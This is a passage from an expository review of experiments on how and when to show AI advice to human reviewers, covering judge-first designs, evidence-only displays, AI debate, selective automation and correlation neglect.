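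Yin and colleagues attribute the advantage to more thorough use of the clinical information and closer engagement with the AI's reasoning. Physicians who judged first were better at telling correct advice from incorrect. They also gained more from good advice that contradicted their initial diagnosis, although commitment to that diagnosis would be expected to make them resist such advice. All the physicians had to think aloud, though, and those who don't might reconsider their reasoning less carefully.

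*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage in a trial with 70 US physicians. The physicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnoses with theirs. They scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% using conventional resources alone. The 3-point difference could easily be due to chance, and the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first, a difference less likely to be due to chance.

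A likely explanation for this result is how the judge-first physicians used the AI. They pasted their own answers into it along with the case, and its output tended to repeat those answers despite an instruction to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, but only 3% of the time when the AI did. Stubbornness doesn't explain the result, because judge-first physicians did change their answers after seeing the AI's output, improving their scores for the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowering them in 12.

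Judge-first display protects the reviewer's independence, but her answer can still influence the AI's output. Developers could prevent this by generating the output before she answers or by keeping her answer out of the AI's input. The Stanford-led trial did neither in its judge-first arm, so that arm tests a second opinion from an AI that had already received the reviewer's answer.

### Advice on request or only on disagreement

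Reviewers can also work alone until they ask for the AI's output, or until their answer differs from the AI's. Kokje and colleagues tested both arrangements in three preregistered experiments on face matching, in which people decide whether two photographs show the same person. The AI was right on 92.5% of pairs. Neither arrangement detectably changed overall accuracy compared with showing everything from the start.

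In the first experiment, 80 people could press a key to see the AI's verdict, and they did so on 26.5% of pairs. They were more likely to follow a verdict they had asked for than one that appeared automatically, probably because they asked when they were unsure. When they didn't ask, they missed the benefit of correct verdicts but also avoided the harm from wrong ones.

These effects almost cancelled out. In the fitted model, for a typical person and face pair, on-demand advice lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points when the AI was right and raised it by about 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. The 6.5-point gain could be due to chance, because the AI made few errors. If these estimates are right, the break-even point is an AI accuracy of just over 91%. On-demand advice is better below that point, and automatic display is better above it. A near-tie is unsurprising for an AI that is right 92.5%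 of the time, because that is so close to the break-even point.

In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict and could also ask for its similarity score for the two faces. They asked on 12.6% of pairs, and followed the verdict less often when they did. Kokje and colleagues infer that people ask for a verdict when they can't decide, but ask for a score when they doubt a verdict. When people asked for the score, they were less accurate if the AI was right and not reliably more accurate if it was wrong. But people chose when to ask, so the pairs they asked about may have been harder.

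In the third experiment, 86 people gave an answer and then saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. The table shows their errors as a share of all decisions.

| Type of error | Verdict shown from the start | Verdict shown only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct verdict | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Accepted a wrong verdict on seeing it | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Made the AI's mistake unprompted, so saw no verdict | not applicable | 1.92% |
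| All errors | 7.70% | 6.83% |

People handled disagreements with the AI well, switching to its answer in 59% of cases when it was right and 16% when it was wrong. Their final accuracy of 93.17% was slightly higher than the AI's, but the margin is too small to be convincing evidence of complementarity. The weakness was that nothing prompted people to look again when they had made the same mistake as the AI. Including these cases, 2.82% of answers matched a wrong AI answer, compared with 2.12% when people saw the AI's output from the start.

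Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. That fits the on-demand experiment better than this one, in which people who saw the AI's verdicts only when they disagreed with it did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Showing verdicts only on disagreement therefore suits an accurate AI, but it is risky where people and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.

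In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025), a large online sample judged whether videos were deepfakes, with advice from an AI shown either while they were deciding or after an initial evaluation. The advice improved detection, but its timing made no difference to performance. Computational modelling suggested that participants' willingness to agree with the AI depended on their trust in it, which they kept adjusting based on how capable they expected it to be.

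*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favourable result for judging first. About 300 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, with help from an AI that was right on 11 of 15 cases. Judging first raised the odds of accepting a wrong AI prediction by about 60%, but had no overall effect on the trust people reported in a questionnaire. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on an answer were more open to the AI's. The result rests on only four wrong predictions, in an imaginary job where mistakes had no consequences, but it shows that judging first does not guarantee protection against accepting the AI's mistakes.

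### Why the results differ

The AI's accuracy doesn't seem to explain these results. If judging first mainly weakened the AI's influence, it should help when the AI is poor and hurt when the AI is good, but the experiments with a known AI accuracy don't show that pattern.

| Experiment | AI accuracy | Result of judging first, compared with display from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Agudo and colleagues (mock trials) | 67% | No detectable difference in AI-assisted accuracy when the AI was wrong |
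| Spillner and colleagues (student outcomes) | 73% | More over-reliance |
| Everett and colleagues (diagnosis) | 87% | No detectable difference in overall score |
| Kokje and colleagues (face matching, disagreement-only) | 92.5% | No detectable difference in overall accuracy |
| Fogliato and colleagues (dog X-rays) | 94% | Less agreement with the AI, and similar accuracy |

The tasks differ in so many other ways that the AI's accuracy could still matter within any one of them, as the break-even figures suggest. Using a highly accurate AI also makes an experiment a weak test of over-reliance, though a realistic test of overall performance, because people see few errors that they could wrongly accept. In the disagreement-only experiment, each person judged 40 pairs under each arrangement, and the AI was wrong on only three of them.

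The results don't follow a consistent pattern by expertise either. Physicians benefited from judging first in one experiment but not in the other, and the veterinary specialists mostly ignored the AI once they had made their diagnoses. Among people without special expertise, forcing designs reduced over-reliance in the meal experiment, but judging first increased it in the student experiment.

How firmly people keep to their first judgment varies just as much. They changed their answers in about 5% of disagreements over dog X-rays, 35% over students and 44% over faces. This may be partly because reconsidering takes more effort in some tasks. A person can look at two faces again in seconds, whereas a veterinary radiologist had 33 findings to revisit on each X-ray. If so, reviewers are least likely to change the first judgments that took them the most work.

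How much the reviewer has to search may explain the split better. Someone comparing two faces has both in full view, so an early verdict can't easily make them overlook one. A diagnosis depends on a history, an examination and test results, and a physician who already has a plausible answer can skim any of these. This fits Yin and colleagues' finding that physicians who judged first processed the clinical information more thoroughly. It also fits the neglect of clinical history in the INSEAD experiment.

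By that reasoning, the physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial should have benefited too, since they spent over ten minutes on each case. The AI tended to repeat their answers, which may have cancelled the benefit. It also scored 87% alone, against the physicians' 75%, so there was less to gain from protecting their independent view. A trial that kept the physician's answer out of the AI's input could test whether the repetition cancelled the benefit. For now, the case for judging first is strongest where the reviewer has information that the AI lacks, or that she might skip if she saw the AI's answer first.

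### The cost in time

Judging first adds a step, but the extra time it takes varies. In the student experiment, people took an average of 16.4 minutes when they judged first, about 19% longer than the 13.8 minutes they took when they saw the prediction immediately. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial took 688 seconds per case when they went first and 631 when the AI did. That difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds once the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions. The veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image under both schedules, although their speeds varied so much that the experiment could have missed a real difference.

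An extra 57 seconds per case adds 19 minutes over 20 cases, which may be worthwhile if the first judgment prevents serious mistakes. Showing advice only on request avoids the second decision altogether, and showing it only on disagreement limits the second decision to items where the reviewer's and the AI's answers differ. None of these timings were measured under the time pressure that pathologists can face, which might lead a reviewer to enter a hasty first judgment just to meet the requirement.

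## The case for showing evidence and withholding the verdict

A reviewer who judges first still sees the AI's verdict afterward. Some researchers would withhold the verdict and show her only the material the AI found. They argue that an AI can find a useful source and then draw the wrong conclusion from it. A reviewer given only the source can still work out the right answer, and she can't skip the reading by copying the AI's conclusion.

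The main test of this idea, a Google DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues, includes a sample of its assistant's output about the vitamin C in strawberries. According to the web pages the assistant quoted, adults need 40 mg a day, and 100 grams of strawberries contain 58.8 mg according to one source and 5 to 50 mg according to another. The assistant used only the 58.8 mg figure in its reasoning and gave a verdict of "accurate" with 95% confidence. The verdict may well be right, but a reviewer would have to read the quotations to notice that the sources disagree.

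When the AI is right, withholding its verdict deprives the reviewer of its most useful output and leaves her to work through the sources herself. She still depends on the AI to choose those sources. The case for showing only evidence therefore rests on two testable claims: that quotations make reviewers more accurate, and that verdicts do more harm overall when the AI is wrong than good when it is right.

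*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), an early test with 80 crowdworkers, gave some support to the second claim. People who read a language model's explanations checked claims faster than people who used a search engine, and about as accurately, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Showing explanations and search results together worked no better than showing search results alone.

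### Nine displays compared

Jain and colleagues built their assistant on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained it on demonstrations by skilled raters who worked through the same steps. The assistant rated a sentence accurate only if it judged every claim in it accurate. The researchers used the majority view of three raters specially trained in fact-checking as the answer key.

The assistant was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for the average unaided rater. Its confidence matched its accuracy well enough for the researchers to identify the sentences it handled badly. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or below, it was right only 60% of the time, compared with 67.3% for unaided people. (One figure caption in the paper gives 69.3%, but 67.3% fits the other results.) The researchers wanted to know whether an assistant could still help people who were more accurate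 than it was.

Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, rated low-confidence sentences. One group had no AI help, and each of the others saw a different display. Everyone could search the web, and those with the assistant received several warnings that it could mislead them. The table gives results for the unaided group and four of the nine displays.

| Display | All 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
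|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing arguments | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row and the AI's 60% accuracy.

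Search results with quotations were the only display that raised overall accuracy by more than chance would easily explain. Reasoning and verdicts together helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out. Raters who saw the confidence figure along with everything else were 84% accurate when the AI was right, but they still did clearly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, even though a figure such as "low (65%)" should have made them more careful.

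Showing a verdict alone did no statistically clear harm when the AI was wrong. Jain and colleagues conclude that raters tend to over-rely on a verdict when it comes with reasoning or a confidence figure. The evidence for this distinction is thin, because a verdict with a confidence figure only just counted as harmful, and one of the displays they classed as harmless had an estimated effect almost as large.

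The benefit of quotations is also less certain than the harm from reasoning and verdicts. A difference as large as the one between 67.3% and 73.3% would arise by chance about 2% of the time in a single comparison, but the chance of at least one such result across nine independent comparisons is about 19%. A drop in accuracy as large as the one when raters saw reasoning and a wrong verdict would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Quotations also did not reliably beat most of the other displays, only opposing arguments and a verdict with a confidence figure.

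Whether quotations alone are better also depends on how accurate the AI is. In the table, adding reasoning and verdicts to the quotations raises reviewers' accuracy by about 7 points when the AI is right and lowers it by about 18 or 19 when the AI is wrong. By the break-even rule, quotations alone are better only if the AI is right on fewer than about 73% of items. The AI was below that level on these 280 sentences because the researchers had set aside the ones it was confident about. On an ordinary mix of sentences, showing everything would be better, based on the same figures.

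### Routing and practice

The researchers accepted the AI's verdicts as final for the sentences it was confident about, and those verdicts were right about 92% of the time. For the other 280 sentences, they used the majority vote of several human raters.

| Who decided | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| The AI alone | 87.7% |
| The AI, with unaided people on low-confidence sentences | 89.3% |
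| The AI, with people who saw search results and quotations on those sentences | 91.3% |

These gains look small because people decided only 15% of the sentences. On those sentences, the AI was right 60% of the time, while their majority vote was right about 71% of the time without help and 84.5% with search results and quotations.

Practice may explain much of the difference between unaided and aided people. The unaided ratings came from the first wave of the study, while the wave that produced the 91.3% result was open to anyone who had taken part earlier. In a third wave, Jain and colleagues tested raters with more practice, with and without help. Unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% on the full set, and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 hard sentences. Individual raters in the 91.3% wave, who had quotations, scored 75.1% on the hard sentences, only one percentage point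 more than the practised raters scored without them.

Quotations gave the practised raters no detectable benefit. Routing reached 90.3% accuracy with unaided people and 90.5% with people who saw quotations. On the hard sentences, raters who saw the assistant's full output, including its confidence, did worse than those who saw nothing (70.0% against 74.1%). The advantage of quotations also seemed to shrink when raters were offered a bonus for accuracy (72.4% against 68.9%), though the reduction could be due to chance. When raters are more accurate, help has fewer errors to correct and can lead them to change more correct answers.

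The third wave also tested whether the full output would do better if people rated more of the sentences on which the AI was confident, and it didn't. With the best cut-off for each display, routing reached 90.7% with quotations, 90.4% with no help and 89.2% with everything shown. The 73% estimate therefore has little practical use for an organization that can route. Once the AI is accurate enough for its verdicts to be worth showing, its own answers are more accurate than the reviewers'. Where people must rate every sentence themselves, those with AI help are still more accurate than those without it, but not more accurate than the AI alone.

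### Whether reviewers read the evidence

Quotations can help only if reviewers read them, and reading takes time. Every display in the DeepMind study made raters slower, and search results alone slowed them most, probably because there was so much to read. In earlier studies of AI answers with links to outside pages, only 10–28% of people clicked the links.

People are more willing to read the evidence when it is already in front of them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims each. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, its certainty and two documents that opened in the same window. Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim. In pilot sessions, people who had to say whether a claim was true often focused on the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers wanted to study reactions to the AI, so they changed the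 question to whether to use its prediction or do more research.

Participants could open the source documents, but they still used 35.7% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 73.4% of its correct ones. Everyone saw a verdict, so the experiment can't show how they would have done without one. But it suggests that written explanations might discourage people from checking the evidence. Of the people who saw only the AI's verdict and certainty, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55–57% of those who also saw a written explanation. A reviewer who reads the explanation instead of the documents may not notice when the AI has misread them. In this experiment, though, people who saw explanations were not detectably more likely to use wrong predictions.

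Reviewers who don't read sources may still find them reassuring. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with no citations, one or five. Citations raised trust even when they were chosen at random, but people who checked them trusted the answers less. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports that links and citations also raised trust when they were incorrect or made up by the AI. In both experiments, the sources came with an answer. If reviewers see only the sources, they have no answer to trust too easily, and those who skip the reading have nothing to copy.

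Even a careful reader depends on which quotations the AI chooses. Jain and colleagues ran the assistant many times on each sentence and displayed the best-scoring output among those that agreed with its most common verdict. The quotations therefore came from a run that had reached that verdict, even when raters couldn't see it. If the verdict was wrong, the quotations might all have supported the wrong conclusion. They did no measurable harm in this study, perhaps because raters could open the full search results or look for other sources themselves. A reviewer who could do neither would be easier to mislead.

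The assistant's software checked that every quotation appeared word for word in the search results. That prevents invented quotations, but not unreliable sources or passages taken out of context. Warren and colleagues left out the names of their sources to keep participants' existing opinions of them out of the study, and many participants complained that they couldn't judge the evidence properly. Some took statistics as a sign of a respectable source. The DeepMind assistant did show where its quotations came from, so raters had more information for judging them.

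### Showing both sides

Debate is another way to give reviewers material without telling them which answer the AI prefers. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a human judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing it.

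The opposing arguments in the DeepMind study neither misled nor helped raters. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored them. Each argument was a complete fact-check with its own quotations, reasoning and verdict, so raters had twice as much to read, and neither argument addressed the other.

Longer debates have worked better. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each had three turns of up to 100 words and could respond to the other's arguments from earlier rounds. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading the debate to 57.6% afterwards. A separate group of judges questioned a single AI that argued for one answer, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

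The debate group had a lot of room to improve because its initial accuracy was below the 50% that guessing would give. The researchers had arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. With around 90 people in one group and 80 in the other, the 9-point difference between their final scores could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports clearer results for claims about COVID-19, where accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single AI adviser.

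The chance to reply may explain why these debates helped when the DeepMind arguments didn't. The judges also differed in how much help they needed. Carro and colleagues chose obscure topics on which many of their judges were mistaken, while the DeepMind raters could look up the facts and were right about two thirds of the time without help.

The single adviser is also a weak baseline for debate. Carro and colleagues assigned it the wrong answer in half of the sessions, so a judge who always believed it would have scored 50%. A real AI normally gives the answer it rates most likely, and a reviewer who believes a good one will usually be right. Debate, or any other way of helping reviewers, is more useful if it makes them more accurate than they would be by simply believing such an AI.

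### Reviewers who know the AI is usually right

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested simple forms of help against this harder standard. They began with an influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a language model answered questions more accurately than either people or the model did alone. Bowman's team thought cross-examining the model had helped.

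Using the original transcripts, Recchia and colleagues found that on factual questions, longer conversations went with worse answers. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, and they did best when they sent none. This suggests that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy is sensible and gives real gains, but it depends on people knowing things the model doesn't, so it won't help them catch mistakes on subjects they don't know. The link may also arise because harder questions lead to longer conversations. It did not appear on questions about long stories, where people had no prior knowledge to use.

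In their first experiment, researchers recruited 192 people to answer four two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants could chat with GPT-3.5, which had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half of the participants first read the AI's arguments for both answers. They finished with 73% accuracy and the rest with 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants would have scored 75% by accepting the AI's direct answer every time.

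According to the extended version of the paper (2025), reading both sides' arguments did make people more accurate when the AI's direct answer was wrong, with no matching loss when it was right. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and each person faced only one wrong answer. Some of the successes also owed little to human judgment. In 20 of the 72 conversations in which people got the right answer after the AI had got it wrong, the AI had switched to the right answer during the chat.

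The second experiment gave people more time and access to the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. They gave an initial probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received a list of AI-written research questions to help them check its answer.

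The lists didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% for people who had them and 74% for people who didn't. GPT-4 alone scored 75%. The quality of the lists was part of the problem. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Online research also made people more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. One participant who had accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports one's existing beliefs.

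Some increase in confidence is reasonable when a search turns up nothing against an answer. Suppose research exposes 30% of the AI's mistakes and never casts doubt on its correct answers. When people find nothing wrong with an answer, the chance that it is right rises from 75% to 81%, so they can reasonably become more confident even in the mistakes they don't find. But their confidence should fall sharply when research exposes a mistake, so average confidence in the wrong answers should fall, whereas in the experiment it rose. Either people gave too much weight to weak support, or the sources they could find and understand were misleading on those questions. Only 12 of the 48 AI answers were wrong, so a few misleading topics could have had a large effect.

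Recchia and colleagues also asked ten people to do the same task using web searches alone, without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as those who saw the answers, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored only 50% and 58.3%. Seeing the AI's answer may have moved everyone's score closer to GPT-4's own 75%, which would help weak researchers and hold back strong ones. Ten people are too few to establish this, and none of them saw quotations chosen by an AI, so the experiment supports withholding the verdict only indirectly.

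A hidden verdict may still influence the reviewer. Recchia and colleagues warn that evaluators often know, or can guess, what a capable AI would say, and may lean towards that answer before looking at any evidence. The raters in the DeepMind study were judging sentences that Gemini had already presented as true, so even those who saw only quotations knew one AI's answer from the start.

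## The case for showing the output only on some cases

AI output can help a reviewer with one item and mislead her on the next. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, re-examined data from the Green and Chen experiment on predicting defendants' behaviour before trial. Seeing an algorithm's estimate made people more accurate on average. But in 36% of cases their own first estimate was better than the algorithm's, and in about a third of those, seeing the algorithm's made them less accurate. People who favour selective display would show the estimate only where it is likely to help.

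A rule for when to show the output has to use something known beforehand, such as the AI's confidence, the type of item or the reviewer's record. Ideally it would show correct outputs and hide wrong ones, but nobody knows which are wrong when the reviewer needs them. Routing is also an alternative to such a rule, as the high-confidence sentences in the DeepMind study showed.

### Measuring reviewers' accuracy at each AI probability

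*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) offers a method for an organization to choose whether to automate an item, send it to a reviewer with the AI's output, or send it to a reviewer without it. The method covers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. The AI gives each statement a probability x of being true, and the probabilities are calibrated, so 70% of the statements given a probability of 70% are true. V(x) is the share of statements that reviewers classify correctly when they see the probability x.

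If the AI decides alone, it calls a statement true when x is above 50% and false when x is below, so its accuracy is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The best accuracy available from automating the statement or showing x to a reviewer is therefore

max{V(x), x, 1 − x}

Agarwal and colleagues call V a "sufficient statistic", meaning that it contains everything the designer needs to know about the reviewers. Reviewers may be overconfident, suspicious of AI, or less diligent when the AI seems sure. In the experiment described below, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it gave a probability of 50%. V already reflects these habits because they affect how often reviewers are right.

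A perfectly rational reviewer who can see the AI's probability would never do worse than the AI, because she could always copy it. V(x) therefore falls below the AI's accuracy only when reviewers use the output badly. If accuracy is all that matters, this misuse is the only reason to automate.

V also predicts how accurate reviewers will be when they don't see the probabilities. Suppose half the statements have an AI probability of 20% and half have 80%, and reviewers who see these figures are right 75% of the time in both groups. Reviewers who don't see them know only that half of the statements are true. The method treats them as if they had seen 50% on every statement, so their predicted accuracy is V(50%). If that is 62%, hiding the output lowers accuracy by 13 percentage points.

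Disclosure works best in this example because V is convex, meaning it curves upward like a bowl. If reviewers stop checking once the AI sounds confident, V can bulge upward in the middle, and a vaguer output may work better. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which a more precise AI cut people's effort by nearly 40%, and people did better overall with a less precise one.

### Running a pilot

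To estimate V, an organization needs a pilot in which reviewers always see the AI's probability and the right answers are known. It first calibrates the AI by grouping items with similar raw scores and replacing each score with the share of items in that group that turned out to be true. It then calculates reviewers' accuracy at each probability, compares it with the AI's, and weights the results by how often each probability will come up. The organization can also use the pilot to predict the results of untested display rules, which helps because there are too many possible rules to test them all.

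In a simple example, the pilot sorts items into three equally large groups by the AI's confidence.

| Group | AI alone | Reviewers shown the output | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unsure | 55% | 70% | Reviewers |
| AI fairly sure | 75% | 74% | AI, barely |
| AI confident | 95% | 88% | AI |

Reviewers who decide every case score 77.3% on average, and the AI alone scores 75%. If reviewers decide only the first group and the AI decides the other two, accuracy rises to 80%. Most of the gain comes from the confident group, where reviewers who can see the AI's answer still overrule it too often.

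The pilot doesn't have to be equally precise for every group. With 100 judgments in each group, the margin of error on reviewers' accuracy would be between 6 and 9 points. That is enough to tell 70% from 55%, and just enough to tell 88% from 95%. Telling 74% from 75% would take more than 7,000 judgments, but a wrong choice there would lower overall accuracy by only a third of a point.

All of these predictions assume that V stays the same when the display rule changes. A reviewer who sees 70% must be as accurate as one who learns only that the AI's probability is equally likely to be 50% or 90%. The wording of the output must not matter either. The assumption can fail when the reviewer and the AI have similar information. In the extreme case, she knows exactly what the AI knows. If she hears that the AI is certain, but not of which answer, she will be right every time because she is certain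 too. If she hears that the AI is at 50%, she will be right half the time because she is also guessing. The average probability is 50% in both cases, so the assumption would require her accuracy to be the same.

### What disclosure added to automation

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on statements drawn from Wikipedia, of which 65% were true. Participants could search the web, but the AI, GPT-4o, could not. In the pilot, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements, seeing the AI's probability that each was true. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, but when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by copying it.

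Based on the pilot, the recommended rule was to automate those more confident cases and give the rest to people, showing them the AI's probability. In a second stage, 2,000 new people tried this rule and four others.

| Who decides | What reviewers see | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Overall share of true statements | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People | AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
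| People | One of three broad probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people | Share of true statements among those delegated | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people | AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

No prediction was off by more than 1.6 points, which is good evidence that V held roughly steady in this task. When people decided every case, showing them the AI's probability added about 3.4 points. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing its probability on the rest added only 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those remaining probabilities were all fairly close to 50%, so reviewers learned little from them. Automation also more than halved the time people spent per statement.

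In the experiment, outputs were most informative on cases where the AI was confident, but the AI could decide those cases better alone. If people had to decide every case, the best rule was to show the output every time, because V was convex. The results therefore support selective automation much more than they support hiding outputs from people who have to decide.

Hiding outputs would also do little to correct these reviewers' overconfidence in their own findings, which reduced their accuracy more than any other mistake. In the pilot, 29% of the statements that people called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, whereas getting people to weight the AI's probability properly would have raised it by only 0.1.

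In a 2026 update, the researchers used the same V to estimate the effect of a better AI without recruiting new participants. GPT-5.6 Sol with web access was right on 86.4% of a sample of the statements. Predicted accuracy was only 83.0% when people decided every statement with Sol's probabilities on the screen. The best rule delegated 13.9% of statements and reached 86.7%, barely better than Sol alone. Sol's real lead over people who see its probabilities is probably larger, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database. The estimate assumes that people would respond to a probability from Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o.

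### Correlation neglect

A stronger argument for hiding some outputs is that when the AI repeats what reviewers already know, they may count the same evidence twice, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. Suppose a reviewer thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, then finds a news article that raises the odds to three to one, making her 75% sure it is true. The AI then calls the claim accurate, and its verdict on its own would also justify odds of three to one. If the verdict is based on the same article, she should stay at 75%, but if she treats it as new evidence, she will multiply the odds to nine to one and become 90% sure.

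Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a reviewer who always makes it. She estimates a number, such as the price of a house, and the model measures the quality of information by its precision, which is higher when errors are smaller. Let b be the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, h that of the reviewer's own information and a that of the AI's. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the reviewer already has. Her expected squared error is

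without the output: 1 / (b + h)

with the output: 1 / T + 2λa / T², where T = b + h + a

The term 1 / T is the error she would have if all the AI's evidence were new to her, and the rest is the extra error caused by the overlap. The table shows the results when b and h are both 1 and she already has 60% of the AI's evidence.

| Precision of the AI | Error of reviewer alone | Error of reviewer with output | Error of AI alone |
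|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.833 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.480 | 0.556 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.400 |

The weakest AI makes her slightly worse, although its output contains some new information. A better one helps, and the best one should decide alone. In general, the output helps this reviewer at any level of AI precision if she has less than half of the AI's evidence. If she has more than half, it helps only when

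a > (2λ − 1)(b + h)

With b and h both at 1, once the overlap passes 75%, she and the AI together can't outperform both her alone and the AI alone at any level of AI precision. The harm can also be larger than in the table. At an overlap of 85% and an AI precision of 0.5, the output raises her error from 0.500 to 0.536.

This suggests that an organization could decide by type of item, hiding a weak AI's output where reviewers and the AI use the same records and showing it where the AI has sources that reviewers lack. Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap should stay fairly stable as AI improves, provided that the AI keeps drawing on the same pool of sources, so an organization wouldn't have to remeasure it for every new model.

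Nobody has yet tested such a rule, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real tasks to future work. The reviewer in their model is also an extreme case, since she knows exactly how precise each source is but never notices that the two share evidence. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Life Science Network, 2026), MIT's account of the research from November, quotes Bennouna calling the result "just an echo chamber". It also describes a second bias in the model, trusting the AI too much or too little.

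The fact-checking experiment was a poor test of correlation neglect. Participants could search the web and GPT-4o couldn't, and their judgments were only weakly correlated among true statements (0.13) and among false ones (0.20). If reviewers and an AI read the same search results, their judgments would probably be much more correlated. Amin and colleagues point out that V is then less likely to stay fixed, so a pilot would be least reliable in the settings where withholding the AI's output could help most.

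Instead of hiding the output, a display could separate evidence the reviewer has already seen from new evidence, which would keep the useful part of the output. Developers could also train an AI to predict what reviewers tend to miss. The researchers in the MIT account suggest that when a radiologist is likely to treat the AI's agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis, the display could show how unsure the AI is and prompt her to look for other information.

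### Rules that learn when to show the output

Software can use past decisions to learn when to show the output, instead of relying on a rule worked out from theory. Noti and Chen trained a model on 6,250 earlier estimates of defendants' risk to predict when the algorithm would be more accurate than the person. They then tested it on 1,096 people, who each gave a first estimate for 50 defendants. When the model predicted that the algorithm's estimate would help, the person saw that estimate and could revise their own. Otherwise, the person's first estimate was final.

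The score in the table is 1 minus the average squared gap between the estimate and the actual outcome, so higher is better. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Score | Share of displayed advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | not applicable |
| At random | 0.755 | 68% |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% |
| When the model expected it to help | 0.781 | 74% |
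| Exactly when it was better than the person's | 0.825 | 72% |

The learned rule beat constant advice while showing the estimate for only 37% of defendants. But it achieved just a fifth of the improvement a perfect rule would have, and people using it still did worse than the algorithm alone. On a simpler score, which doesn't square the gap, the learned rule had a larger advantage and outperformed the algorithm. But that score is a poor guide because about 70% of defendants in the wider data kept to their release terms. Rating everyone at 0% risk would have scored about 0.70 on it, higher than any group in the experiment.

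Compared with constant advice, the learned rule reduced false alarms from 38% to 23% but raised the share of violations that people missed from 42% to 51%. A court that cared more about missed violations might prefer constant advice despite its lower score.

A rule can also call for showing only part of an output. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which participants chose which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person. The software could show them nothing, only an explanation, or a recommendation with an explanation, or it could leave them to ask for help.

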